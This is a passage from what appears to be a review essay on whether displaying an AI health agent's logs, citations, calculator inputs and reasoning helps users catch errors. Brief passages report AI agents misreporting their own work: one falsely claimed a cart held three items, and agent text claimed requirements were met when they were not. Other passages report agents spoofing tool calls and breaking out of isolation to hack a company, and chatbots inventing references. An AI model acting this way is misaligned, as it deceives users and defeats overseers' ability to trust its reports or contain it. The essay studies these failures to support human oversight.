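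Logs aren't tamper-proof either. Smyth and colleagues describe an incident in which OpenAI agents that were supposed to run in isolation hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The evaluator METR found clear evidence of spoofed tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts. Those agents could do far more on a computer than a health agent with eight fixed functions, so tampering is a minor worry for most health products, but it is still a good reason to keep the log where the agent can't write to it.

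Linking each statement in an answer to the logged result behind it would save users much of the work of comparing the two. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), a study of agents' plans, reports and logs, describes existing systems that create these links as the model writes. In the hypertension example, "your HOMA-IR is high" would link to the calculator's output. "Insulin resistance is raising your blood pressure" would have no link, because the agent never fetched a blood pressure reading and no tool tested the cause. The app could mark that sentence as the model's own inference, so that even users who wouldn't think to look for a blood pressure reading would see that something was missing.

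The links between sentences and tool results need checking too, since a model could attach a real result to a sentence that the result doesn't support. Ordinary software can check numbers by comparing the figure in the answer with the figure in the log, but claims in prose are harder to check. The automatic checker in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* missed unfaithful claims and raised false alarms, and the paper recommends using such checks to support human review rather than replace it.

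For the diabetes agent, a number check would have caught the protein error only if the response generator had introduced it. If the error came from the calculator, the answer would have passed the check, and the link would have led the user to the same wrong number.

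## Audits of the sources and risk calculators that the steps name

An agent can report its steps accurately and still cite a web page that does not contain its advice, or run a stroke risk calculator with the wrong medical history. Several recent audits therefore check the sources and calculations rather than whether the steps happened.

### Checking each statement against its source

In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) audited Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear above ordinary search results. In September 2026 they sent Google about 3,600 questions from HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations for which physicians wrote marking criteria. Google returned an Overview for 96.4% of the questions.

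The Overviews contained 24,060 statements. For each statement with a citation, the researchers used a classifier called HallOumi to check whether any of the cited pages supported it. If they couldn't open one of the pages and the others didn't support the statement, they left it unscored, since the missing page might have supported it. They were able to score 12,175 statements. They checked 100 by hand and agreed with the classifier on 81. In most of the disagreements, the classifier had missed real support.

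After correcting for the classifier's mistakes, Agnoli and colleagues estimated that the cited pages supported 56.7% of the Overview statements that cited them. Of all statements, 20.8% were factual claims with no citation.

In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The Overview included advice to keep the child awake, but none of the pages it cited did. A parent who saw the links would reasonably assume that the advice came from one of them.

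SourceCheckup, an audit published in Nature Communications in 2025, also compared chatbots' medical statements with the sources they cited. According to *When fluency outpaces provenance*, the audit found that valid links didn't guarantee that the sources fully supported an answer, even when the model had retrieved documents before writing.

### Invented references

In a BMJ Open audit, Nicholas Tiller and colleagues put 250 questions to five popular chatbots in February 2025. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* reports that references averaged 40% for completeness and that no chatbot gave a fully accurate reference list, partly because they invented some citations. The team worded its questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation, so ordinary questions might produce better answers. The chatbots are also nearly two years old.

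Newer systems still invent references, though less often than older ones. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) found that 3–13% of web addresses were fabricated. *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools*, a cardiology test, found that no tool invented a reference when the researchers asked for up to ten. When they asked for longer lists, ChatGPT-5 invented ten references (17%), all after the eleventh entry. Agents seem more likely to invent references once they run out of real ones.

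This is the easiest citation error to catch, because a user can try the link or look for the page in the execution log.

### Real references that don't support the statement

It takes more work to catch a real paper cited for a claim it doesn't support. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a test of agents on unsolved biomedical research questions, found that nearly all the papers cited by three models existed. But an AI judge rated only 37.4% of the 4,649 real citations as supporting the claim, 46.7% as supporting it in part, and 15.9% as the wrong paper. A second AI judge put the share of wrong papers at 10.6%. Answers with wrong-paper citations were about as likely as others to look well grounded otherwise, so readers couldn't tell from an answer's general quality which citations to check.

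Even a system designed for traceable evidence often cited abstracts that didn't directly state its claims. *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) checked 200 claims about rare diseases against the abstracts they cited. The abstracts directly stated 53% of the claims and contradicted 1%. For the rest, the abstract was on the right topic but didn't make the claim, though some of the full papers may have. One of the two contradicted claims gave a prevalence of 6%, but the paper it cited reported 4.2%.

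The results are better for common patient questions. Ekenci and Altan (2026), in *Comparison of ChatGPT-Generated Patient Information on Testicular Cancer Across Two Assessment Periods*, asked ChatGPT the same 61 questions in December 2024 and August 2026. The share of high-quality sources rose from 77.4% to 96.9%, but the share that fully supported the claims rose only from 80.1% to 86.4%. Ekenci and Altan asked for references after ChatGPT had answered. References supplied this way may agree with the answer, but they aren't evidence of where it came from.

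Agnoli and colleagues found that the accuracy of the Overviews was unrelated to how well the cited pages supported their statements. They had a language model grade the Overviews against the physicians' criteria. The Overviews earned 54.2% of the points for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness. When physicians had anticipated a specific inaccurate or harmful claim, 22.2% of the Overviews made it.

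That suggests an Overview's citations may be a poor guide to its accuracy, although classifier errors would hide some of any real relationship. In the dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues, citation support did help separate right answers from wrong ones, but physicians were judging the citations for a single diagnosis, whereas an Overview can contain nine well-supported statements and one dangerous one.

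### Weak sources

A page can contain exactly what the agent wrote and still be a poor basis for advice. Agnoli and colleagues found that the Overviews cited 44.4% of the top five ordinary search results for the same question. They relied more on commercial health publishers such as WebMD and Healthline, and less on academic and government sources. Their sources also scored lower on four of six credibility criteria, which include named authors, dates and disclosed conflicts of interest. Of the Overviews on high-risk questions, 17.6% cited no sources, compared with 6.4% of those on low-risk questions.

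Better sources can make the answers more accurate. *Evaluating Web Retrieval–Assisted Large Language Models With and Without Whitelisting* (Masanneck, Epping and colleagues, 2025) tested three models from the AI search company Perplexity on 130 neurology questions. When the researchers restricted searches to the American Academy of Neurology and its journals, the share of correct answers rose from 60% to 78% for the basic model and by about eight percentage points for the two better ones. This probably overstates the benefit, because the researchers wrote the questions from the Academy's own guidelines, so a restricted search was very likely to find the right documents.

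The most extreme case is bixonimania, an eye condition that researchers invented in 2024. They posted fake studies of it online, including one that said "this entire paper is made up." According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is a chatbot your doctor?*, chatbots were describing the condition as real within weeks. A citation audit that checked only whether the source existed and supported the statement would have passed these answers.

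### A stroke score, one step at a time

A risk calculator can mislead users in a similar way. Doctors use a score called CHA₂DS₂-VASc to estimate stroke risk in people with atrial fibrillation, a common irregular heartbeat, and to decide who should take a blood thinner. A 62-year-old man with atrial fibrillation might ask an agent whether he needs a blood thinner.

The agent first has to choose the score. CHA₂DS₂-VASc is for people with diagnosed atrial fibrillation, so an agent shouldn't use it just because someone's watch has reported an irregular pulse. The score also has more than one version. European guidelines from 2024 drop the point for being female, so two calculators could give the same woman different totals even if both work correctly.

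Next, the agent has to find the calculator's inputs. Years ago the man had a transient ischaemic attack, or "mini-stroke", but only an old letter from another hospital mentions it. The agent reads his current list of diagnoses, doesn't find the attack there and sends "no" to the calculator.

| Risk factor | Points available | Agent's calculation | Correct calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | 1 | 0 | 0 |
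| High blood pressure | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Age | 1 for 65–74, 2 for 75 and over | 0 | 0 |
| Diabetes | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Earlier stroke, mini-stroke or clot | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Vascular disease, such as a past heart attack | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Female sex | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 0 | 2 |

The calculator adds up the points correctly and returns 0. The agent interprets that score correctly and tells the man that his risk is low and he doesn't need a blood thinner. But one of the seven inputs was wrong, though nothing in the log looks odd. With the right input he would have scored 2, and guidelines recommend a blood thinner for men with that score. Estimates vary between studies, but they typically put an untreated patient's yearly stroke risk under 1% at a score of 0 and around 2% at a score of 2.

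Formulas that use lab values can go wrong in the same way. Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, reproduce a kidney function calculation for an 87-year-old man who weighs 48 kg and has a blood creatinine of 1.4 mg/dL:

Creatinine clearance = (140 − age) × weight ÷ (72 × creatinine) = (53 × 48) ÷ (72 × 1.4) = 25.2 mL/min

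If an agent instead used a creatinine of 0.9 from an earlier hospital stay, it would get 39.3 mL/min. Doctors reduce or avoid several drugs when clearance is below 30, so the man might get a dose that is too high for his kidneys. A careful user who redid the calculation would also get 39.3.

Bigger mistakes are often safer because they are easier to notice. A European lab would report the same creatinine as about 124 µmol/L. If the agent entered 124 as mg/dL, the formula would return 0.3 mL/min, which any clinician would reject immediately.

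### What the calculator benchmarks found

*MedCalc-Bench*, published in 2024, tests whether language models can do such calculations from a patient's notes. It covers 55 calculators. The original paper concluded that no model was reliable enough for clinical use. GPT-4 got about half of the questions right when it had to supply each formula and do the arithmetic itself.

Calculator tools removed much of this difficulty. *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?*, a 2026 review, reports an early experiment by Goodell and colleagues in which such tools cut wrong answers from 64% to 4.8% in GPT-based agents and from 88% to 16% in Llama-based ones. As with the diabetes agent, the tools improved the answers whether or not anyone saw the steps.

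Krohn-Grimberghe (2026), in *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, got a similar improvement by adding the calculator's formula to the prompt. This raised the accuracy of GLM-4.6V, a mid-range model, from 52% to 82%. GPT-5.2, with search and tools, solved 140 of the 198 questions that GLM-4.6V still got wrong. If GPT-5.2 also solved every question GLM-4.6V had answered correctly, its accuracy would be about 95%, or 97% without the penalty for disputed and faulty reference answers.

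Krohn-Grimberghe estimated that recalling the formula accounted for about 30 percentage points of the benchmark's difficulty, and extracting the right values from the notes for only 3–5. But a calculator can't fix extraction errors, so as formula and arithmetic mistakes disappear, a larger share of the remaining errors will be correct calculations from the wrong facts, as with the missed mini-stroke.

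A model can also reach a correct final answer through faulty steps. Krohn-Grimberghe's survey of earlier results includes an evaluation in which GPT-4o scored 62.7% on final answers but only 43.6% when the steps had to be right too. This suggests about 30% of its correct answers contained a faulty step. A language model graded the steps, and GPT-4o was writing out calculations rather than calling tools, so this is only a rough guide to how often health agents are right by luck.

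### Errors in the benchmark's own answers

The benchmark's creators had GPT-4 extract the facts from each patient's notes and used ordinary code to calculate the reference answer. Both stages produced errors fairly often. Krohn-Grimberghe found over 20 errors in the calculators' code. In one calculator, a misspelling of "liver disease" meant that no patient with the condition received points for it. The code for HOMA-IR, the insulin resistance index that the hypertension agent used, multiplied where it should have divided to convert units.

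Ye and colleagues had five copies of an AI agent recalculate each answer without seeing the original. They concluded that at least 27% of the 1,047 test answers were probably wrong or impossible to calculate from the notes. In one of these cases, GPT-4 seemed to have confused haemoglobin with albumin. In another, the question applied a correction for high blood sugar to a patient whose blood sugar was low. Physicians then worked out 50 of the most disputed cases themselves, and agreed with the new answers on 37 and the original ones on 10.

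Four leading models from February 2026 scored between 62% and 69% against the original answers and 16 to 23 points higher against the corrected ones. The higher scores are probably more accurate, but most of the corrected answers come from an AI model, which can make the same mistakes as the models being tested. Newer models may score even higher.

These coding errors went unnoticed in a published dataset that many researchers used, so health apps could easily contain similar ones. A model can also write the calculators itself, and *AgentMD* describes a collection of over 2,000 that one produced from abstracts of medical papers. A sample of 100 passed 91.6% of the unit tests. That rate is impressive for automatic work, but an agent that faithfully reports what the calculators return would still give users a lot of wrong results.

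### Do agents notice when a tool is wrong?

A capable agent might realise that a calculator's answer made no sense. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* with 14 models and three tools: web search, another language model that summarised documents, and a program that ran code. None of the tasks was medical. The researchers let each tool work normally, then changed the part of its output that mattered, for example by replacing the name of Germany's chancellor with his predecessor's.

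When the false results were plausible, agents repeated them in 68.0% of cases for search, 40.1% for the summaries and 35.5% for code. Some of this is reasonable, since people give agents tools to supply what the model doesn't know. But the rates were 56.4%, 26.8% and 33.5% on questions the same models had answered correctly without a tool. Four stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, repeated about half of the false search results in a smaller test.

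Health agents often look up information and use it in a calculation. In an experiment with such tasks, accuracy fell from over 98% to between 20% and 26% when both the lookup and calculation tools returned false results. Real tools rarely fail together, so the experiment measures how poorly agents resist false results but doesn't estimate how often users get them.

Only 4.2% of the final answers that repeated a false search or code result included a warning, and most of those came from one model. But when two Qwen models repeated a false code result, their reasoning text mentioned a conflict in at least 88% of cases and the correct value in at least 64%. Agents also tended to call the tool more often when its results were false.

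Here the displayed steps would tell users something that the answer leaves out. Even a user who doesn't understand the formula could see three calls to the same calculator with the same inputs as a sign of doubt. Full reasoning text would be better still, but summaries may not be enough, since those for two GPT models mentioned a conflict in only 4% and 14% of the comparable cases. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues that research agents should point out contradictions instead of glossing over them.

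Yang and colleagues gave six models one of three added instructions and measured how often the models still repeated plausible false results.

| Added instruction | Search | Summaries | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 39.0% | 40.2% |
| Report conflicts and explain the basis for the answer | 72.0% | 38.0% | 38.6% |
| Check conflicting results with more tool calls | 70.0% | 35.2% | 30.4% |
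| Compare results with prior knowledge | 67.6% | 29.3% | 31.2% |

Asking agents to disclose conflicts barely reduced the errors, but it could still be worthwhile if it produced more warnings, since a user who knows about a conflict can look into it. Asking for comparison with prior knowledge worked best for search and summaries, but it also made agents doubt good results, and their accuracy with correct search results fell from 94.2% to 90.9%. Extra checking caused almost no such drop and is probably the best of the three for a health agent. The check would preferably use a different calculator, because a faulty one will return the same wrong answer again.

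### Who could find which error

Anyone could spot some of these errors if the display showed every input, the points for each, and a link for each statement. Spotting others would require medical training or the patient's record. The table gives a rough judgement of which errors a reader who checks could spot.

| Error | User | Clinician without the record |
|---|---|---|
| Invented reference | Yes, by trying the link | Yes |
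| Page doesn't contain the statement | Often, if it is free to read and in plain language | Yes |
| Weak or outdated source | Sometimes | Usually |
| Points added up wrongly | Yes | Yes |
| Wrong score for the condition | Rarely | Usually |
| Error in the calculator's formula | By trying another calculator | By trying another calculator, or if the result looks implausible |
| Wrong age, weight or known diagnosis | Often | Rarely |
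| Lab value from the wrong date | Only if the display includes the date | Only if the display includes the date |

Users are better placed than clinicians to spot errors in their own history. The man with atrial fibrillation may well remember his mini-stroke, and a line reading "Earlier stroke or mini-stroke: no" would give him a chance to correct it. A clinician looking at the same screen would have no reason to doubt it. The inputs are therefore probably the most useful part of a calculator's log to show, as long as the app uses words a patient understands rather than "Prior thromboembolism: 0".

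But he can only correct an entry if he knows it is wrong. If a scan had shown signs of an old stroke and nobody had told him, neither he nor the clinician could find the mistake without opening his record.

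## Experiments with visible steps and reasoning outside medicine

A user who is able to recognize an error still has to look in the right place to find it. Several recent experiments measured how often people do so when an AI shows its steps or reasoning. None involved medical advice, but they are the closest tests so far of whether displayed steps themselves help.

### Checking a web agent's work

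*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that does tasks in a web browser. The agent lists its plan, describes each action in text and takes regular screenshots as it works. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who already knew about AI agents, so ordinary users would probably do worse.

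In the opening study, participants gave the agent three tasks at once and could watch, interrupt and correct it. Of the attempts that finished, 1 of 9 pizza orders and 5 of 10 collections of tuna recipes were wrong. The hardest task was working out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and 10 of 12 attempts were wrong.

In the failed pizza order, the participant had added garlic puffs and fries. The agent wrote that the cart held three items, and the participant believed this, although the cart in the browser held only two. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues call the agent's text a log, but it seems to consist mostly of the agent's descriptions of its own actions. The false entry was therefore probably one of these descriptions, and a record of what the shop's website returned might have exposed the error.

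The aquarium errors were harder to see. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of the participants in those attempts noticed, and none of them reached the correct answer. Only two people noticed that the agent had assumed the family didn't live in Washington State, which affects the price. Another saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website but trusted it anyway. Participants found the agent's text long and repetitive, and several looked mainly at the final answer.

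### Flowcharts, citations and requirements

Since people struggled with the full list of steps, the researchers made three shorter displays by hand:

- A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order.
- A cited summary explained the answer in a short text, with links to screenshots.
- A list of requirements and assumptions left the order of events aside. It showed what had to be true for the answer to be correct, whether the agent had met each condition, and what the agent had taken for granted.

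Twelve people, eight of them from the earlier study, looked at finished tasks and judged whether the agent's answers were correct. They could still open the full list of steps.

| Display | Correct verdicts on wrong answers | Correct verdicts on right answers | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Cited summary | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

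People who accepted a wrong answer often said the process had looked reasonable. One wrote, "I could follow a similar process as it did." Judging an answer this way tests only the plan. A flowchart that reads "fetch lab results, calculate risk, write advice" looks just as reasonable when the lab results are from the wrong year.

The ranking of the displays is uncertain because each display was used with different tasks, and the flowchart's tasks may have been harder. Participants also gave only about two dozen verdicts on wrong answers for each display. The list of requirements had drawbacks too. Participants took the longest with it and went back to the full list of steps more often (eight times, compared with four for the flowchart and two for the cited summary). Some found it confusing that conclusions were separated from the process that led to them.

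One participant preferred the list because it showed what the agent couldn't find. The flowchart and the cited summary struck this person as more confident than the agent's work justified.

### Faster checking, but no more errors found

For the last study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues added the requirements and assumptions to Magentic-UI's full list of steps. A green tick, yellow question mark or red cross showed whether the agent had met each requirement, and clicking an item opened the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished answers, half of which were wrong. They saw four answers with this display and four with the ordinary one.

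People who caught an error took 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the old one, a difference of about two thirds of a standard deviation (effect size g = −0.65). But the study was so small that the confidence interval includes zero. Overall accuracy was 77% with the new display and 73% with the old one, which is not a meaningful difference (g = 0.18). People who missed an error were more confident with the new display (4.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.6 with the old one; g = 0.85).

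The small gain in accuracy came from rejecting fewer correct answers, not from catching more errors. The averages in the paper imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, but rejected two correct answers with the old display and none with the new one. If an agent is right 80% of the time, an answer the user accepts would be about 89% likely to be correct with the old display and 90% with the new one. This improvement is far too small to justify a large increase in confidence.

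The green ticks may be part of the reason. The researchers ticked a requirement whenever the agent's text claimed to have met it, even if it hadn't, so a tick could reassure people about a step that had gone wrong. Participants also tended to check what was easy to check, such as arithmetic, and miss errors elsewhere. They could use the browser freely, and many redid the task themselves, which may have hidden some of the difference between the displays.

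I still expect this kind of list to suit health advice better than a flowchart, because it can include things the agent never did.

 For the hypertension question, it might look like this:

| Requirement or assumption | Status |
|---|---|
| Recent blood pressure reading | Not found |
| Current medicines | Not found |
| Glucose and insulin results | Found |
| Assumes the user was fasting before the blood test | Not confirmed |

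With this checklist, someone who wouldn't think to look for a blood pressure reading could see that the agent didn't have one. Developers could ask clinicians to write the requirements for common questions in advance, and ordinary software could fill in most of the statuses from the execution log, so the ticks would no longer depend on the agent's account of its own work. None of these studies tested such a version.

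### When the user knows something the AI doesn't

People often know things about their own health that an agent doesn't, and good advice can depend on whether they use that knowledge. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) studied a similar situation with 752 people who acted as hiring managers.

Each job candidate had ratings from 1 to 5 for education, experience and personality fit. The correct decisions came from a formula that gave the most weight to personality fit. Participants made a decision, saw an AI's recommendation and then decided again, earning 7.5 cents for each correct decision. For the first 20 candidates, neither the participants nor the AI had the personality rating. For the next 20, participants had it, and the researchers told them that the AI didn't.

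One group saw only a message that the AI was thinking. The other groups also saw its reasoning, either as one line of argument or as three that reached the same conclusion.

| | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI when both had the same information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement with the AI when the user knew more | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
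| Accuracy gained from the extra information | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

Participants in every group rightly relied less on the AI once they had more information than it did. But those who saw its reasoning cut their reliance less and benefited less from the extra information. Longer reasoning didn't make people agree with the AI noticeably more than brief reasoning did.

The loss of accuracy is probably a little smaller than it appears in the last row. The row compares accuracy on the second 20 candidates with accuracy on the first 20. Seeing the reasoning had already made people slightly more accurate on the first 20, which may explain part of their smaller gain. The rise in agreement is harder to dismiss, because it was largest when the AI lacked the most important fact and everyone knew it.

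The man with atrial fibrillation is in a similar position to the hiring managers if he remembers a mini-stroke that the agent never found. A fluent explanation of why his stroke risk is low could make him less likely to object. He is worse off than they were in that nobody has told him what the agent is missing. He would learn this from seeing the calculator's inputs, but the experiment suggests that persuasive reasoning beside them could weaken their effect.

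On the other hand, a past mini-stroke is much more striking than a personality rating of 4 out of 5, so he might hold on to it more firmly than the participants held on to a rating.

### Summaries that raise trust but not scores

Many AI products show a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the full text. *Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026) compared several formats in an experiment with 559 people. Each participant answered ten logic questions in the style of the US law school admission test and had to consult an AI on every one. The researchers chose questions on which the AI was right exactly half the time.

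| | Answer only | Summary and answer | Full reasoning, then answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-5 | GPT-5 | gpt-oss-20b |
| Questions answered correctly | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Participants' own estimate | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Trust in the AI (1–5) | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |

In the fairest comparison, between the two groups that used GPT-5, the summary raised trust but left the number of correct answers essentially unchanged.

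The group that saw the full reasoning did worse, but two other differences could have lowered its scores, so the result doesn't show that long reasoning harms performance. The researchers used a different model for this group because GPT-5 doesn't reveal its full reasoning. They also hid the AI's answer behind a button, which people had to press after the reasoning appeared.

Participants in all three groups thought they had done much better than they had. Their confidence was slightly higher on questions they got right than on those they got wrong, and neither kind of reasoning made them better at telling the two apart. Someone who reads an agent's reasoning about their symptoms might likewise feel better informed without getting better at telling good advice from bad.

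Some people used the reasoning well. About 29% of those who saw summaries and 21% of those who saw the full reasoning said they formed their own answer first and then compared it with the AI's. People with health questions often can't do this because they have no answer of their own to compare.

### Obvious mistakes and confident wording

People might still benefit from visible reasoning if they noticed when it was wrong. In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) showed 68 people an AI's answers to simple factual questions, along with reasoning that was either sound or flawed. One question was whether Miami is on the American West Coast. The AI correctly answered no, but the flawed version of its reasoning placed Miami in California.

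Participants accepted 94% of the answers with sound reasoning and 86% of those with flawed reasoning. In the Miami example, the answer was right in both versions, so someone who already knew where Miami is could sensibly accept it despite the flawed reasoning. The experiment therefore shows that flawed reasoning makes people somewhat more suspicious, but it doesn't show how often they would reject a wrong answer because of it.

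A single sentence about confidence had at least as much effect. People accepted 96% of the AI's answers when it added that it was certain of its reasoning, 84% when it expressed doubt, and 91% when it added nothing. The researchers assigned these sentences regardless of whether the reasoning was sound, so the sentences gave no information about its soundness. A health agent could therefore probably get people to accept more of its answers by ending every explanation, sound or not, with "I'm confident in this analysis".

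Every participant had access to some reasoning, so the experiment can't show whether hiding it would have been better. Results didn't clearly differ between people who saw the reasoning immediately, after a delay or only when they clicked a button. But each group had only 22 or 23 people, too few to rule out a modest effect.

### Approving the steps one at a time

An agent can also involve users as it works, so that they check one step at a time instead of a long record at the end. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people and an agent running on GPT-3.5, now a very old model. The agent wrote a plan for each of six everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill or booking a flight, and then carried it out in a simulation. Some participants could edit the plan, some could approve or correct each action, some could do both, and some could do neither.

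Three of the plans were correct and three had flaws. Participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce the right outcome. Depending on the task and group, 75–97% trusted the correct plans, but only 3–27% distrusted the flawed ones. Their overall score was about 50%, the same as if they had trusted every plan.

This somewhat exaggerates how gullible people were. The agent carried out the flawed credit card plan correctly in 78% of the fully automatic runs, so participants who trusted it had some reason to, though the researchers counted their trust as misplaced. But editing plans or approving actions didn't make people's trust more accurate, and it took more mental effort.

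When people could edit the correct plan for setting an alarm, the share of correct results fell from 95% to 75% in the runs without step-by-step approval. A health app that lets users correct its inputs would face the same risk, since some users will replace a right value with a wrong one.

Having users approve each action clearly helped with only one task, a trip to Japan, where the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. When the agent used its own plan, approval raised correct results from 6% to 23%. Most attempts still failed, but people could catch this error by comparing the agent's choice with the instructions in front of them. Checking a list of inputs against one's own medical history is a similar comparison.

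*Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) presents an Excel agent that pauses after each important step to explain it, show the formula and let the user ask questions or request a change. Sixteen people used this agent for one task and, for another, used an ordinary agent that made all its changes at once and then summarised them.

People understood the step-by-step agent's work better. When they explained what it had done, they made an average of 4.4 relevant points, compared with 2.9 for the ordinary agent. They also felt more in control, and many said they trusted it more. But they completed about as many subtasks with it (53%) as with the ordinary agent (50%). They noticed slightly more problems per session (2.1 compared with 1.75), but with so few people this could easily be chance.

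One participant said that trusting the agent more meant they "didn't feel the need to be as thorough." Being able to inspect every step could therefore lead someone to inspect fewer of them, though this is only one person's account. Only 38% of participants used the feature that showed the underlying formulas.

Experts seem to prefer checking the result against the original data. Hugie, Irger and colleagues (2026), in *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses*, observed ten scientists using Anthropic's Claude Science agent to analyse their own images of tissue. Eight had trouble following what the agent was doing. Four opened their data in a separate image viewer they already knew. One of them couldn't tell why the agent was still running and decided to stop it. This scientist then looked through its files and logs, and finally settled the question by looking at the image.

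The equivalent in a health app would be a link from "your potassium is normal" to the original lab report, with the date and the lab's reference range. Many patients could compare their result with that range, even though they can't judge a tissue image.

### The average effect of explanations

These experiments are small or use unusual tasks, so the larger literature on AI explanations is a useful comparison. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined results from 27 articles in which people chose between fixed options, such as whether a review was genuine. People with AI advice and explanations did better than people with no help. But they did only slightly better than people with AI advice alone, in a comparison that covered 7,706 participants.

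Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from the advice itself, much as the diabetes agent's improvement came mostly from its food database and calculator. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so the true benefit may be even smaller. The type of explanation also made no significant difference, whether it highlighted important features, gave similar examples or described what would have changed the AI's answer.

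Most explanations of these kinds are short and come from a separate method for analysing a model's prediction, whereas an agent's displayed steps can be logs or pages of reasoning text. We therefore can't use the average to predict exactly what effect displaying those steps would have. The average is still a sensible starting point, and a developer who expects a large improvement from showing steps should have to produce evidence.

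### Why people trust visible steps

Researchers have proposed several reasons why visible steps might raise trust without helping people find errors.

People may respond to the presence of an explanation more than to its content. Malin Eiband and colleagues tested this in 2019 with a prototype app that gave nutrition advice. Thirty people received no explanation, a real one, or a "placebic" one, which looks like an explanation but contains no useful information. The placebic explanations led to about as much trust as the real ones. Fernandes and colleagues suspect that something similar happened in their full-reasoning group, where 35% of people used the AI mainly as a source of answers.

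The hiring experiment fits this idea, since one line of reasoning had about as much effect as three. But the content must matter somewhat, because Sun and colleagues found that people accepted fewer answers when the reasoning was flawed.

Visible effort may also impress people. In *The Labor Illusion* (2011), Ryan Buell and Michael Norton tested this with simulated travel and dating websites. Some versions showed the site's work while people waited, which they call operational transparency. People sometimes preferred a site that made them wait and showed its work to one that gave identical results instantly. They believed the site had put in more effort for them and valued the service more. Progress lines such as "Checking your lab results" could have the same effect in a health app, even if users learn nothing from them.

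Effort probably doesn't fully explain the effect, though. In the hiring experiment by Chen and colleagues, even the group shown no reasoning saw a message that the AI was thinking, so the higher agreement in the other groups must have come from the reasoning text or its word-by-word appearance on screen.

Another proposed reason people overestimate their scores is that clear, fluent text can make them feel they have understood a problem, which they may take as a sign that they solved it. Fernandes and colleagues looked for this effect by testing whether overestimation was better predicted by people's ratings of their trust in the AI or of how interesting and enjoyable they found it. Enjoyment predicted overestimation even after accounting for trust, while trust didn't clearly predict it after accounting for enjoyment.

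This is fairly weak evidence for the theory. The researchers measured enjoyment rather than ease of reading, and the two ratings were closely related (r = 0.65). They also didn't vary enjoyment experimentally, so people who thought they were doing well may simply have enjoyed the task more.

The remaining explanation is that checking takes effort. In 2023, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues asked people to find the exit of a maze with an AI's help, and varied how hard the maze was, how hard the explanation was to use and how much money was at stake. Sabouri and colleagues summarise the result as showing that people rely less on wrong advice when an explanation makes it easy enough to check, and accept the advice when checking seems to take more effort than it is worth.

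I find this the most useful of the four explanations for designing an interface, since it suggests making the important checks quicker.

Making answers quicker to check may not be enough. The list of requirements in the last Magentic-UI study seemed to save people time, but they caught no more errors. Interfaces can also make people think before they see the AI's answer. Hugie and colleagues describe earlier work by Zana Buçinca and others in which this reduced over-reliance, but participants gave the most effective designs the lowest ratings. A company that chooses its interface by user satisfaction would probably reject those designs.

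### What carries over to health advice

Visible reasoning makes people agree with an AI more without making them much better at telling when it is wrong. This finding appeared in different forms in hiring decisions and logic questions, and it is the one most likely to apply to health advice, since it doesn't seem specific to those tasks. People will probably also accept a health agent's wrong answer because its process looks reasonable. If anything, this should be more common in medicine, where most users don't know what a good process would include.

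The size of these effects is much less certain. A wrong hiring decision cost participants 7.5 cents, while someone deciding whether to take a blood thinner has a strong reason to check the agent's answer. But that person may also be tired, frightened or in pain, and may have no practical way to check. A patient can't repeat a blood test at home, for example, whereas Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues let participants look up prices and redo the agent's searches.

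The experiments also contained far more errors than a good health agent should make. Half of the answers in the last Magentic-UI study were wrong, as was half of the AI's advice on the logic questions. Such frequent mistakes gave participants reason to stay alert. Someone whose health agent has been right for months will probably check less carefully, and could miss a larger share of errors than the 11 in 24 that people missed when checking Magentic-UI.

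Health users know their own history, an advantage most of these participants lacked. Listing the facts the agent used and those it couldn't find therefore seems more promising than explaining why its reasoning was sensible. The hiring experiment is a warning against showing both without testing the combination.

None of these studies included patients or health professionals making medical decisions. Other experiments have tested step-by-step explanations with radiologists and visible thinking in a wellbeing chatbot, and can show whether medical training or a personal problem changes how people respond.

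## Experiments with doctors and other clinicians

Doctors are better placed than most users to check an AI's reasoning because they know what to consider when making a diagnosis. If displayed steps help anyone catch errors, they should help doctors. The most favourable result so far comes from an experiment with radiologists.

### Radiologists and step-by-step explanations

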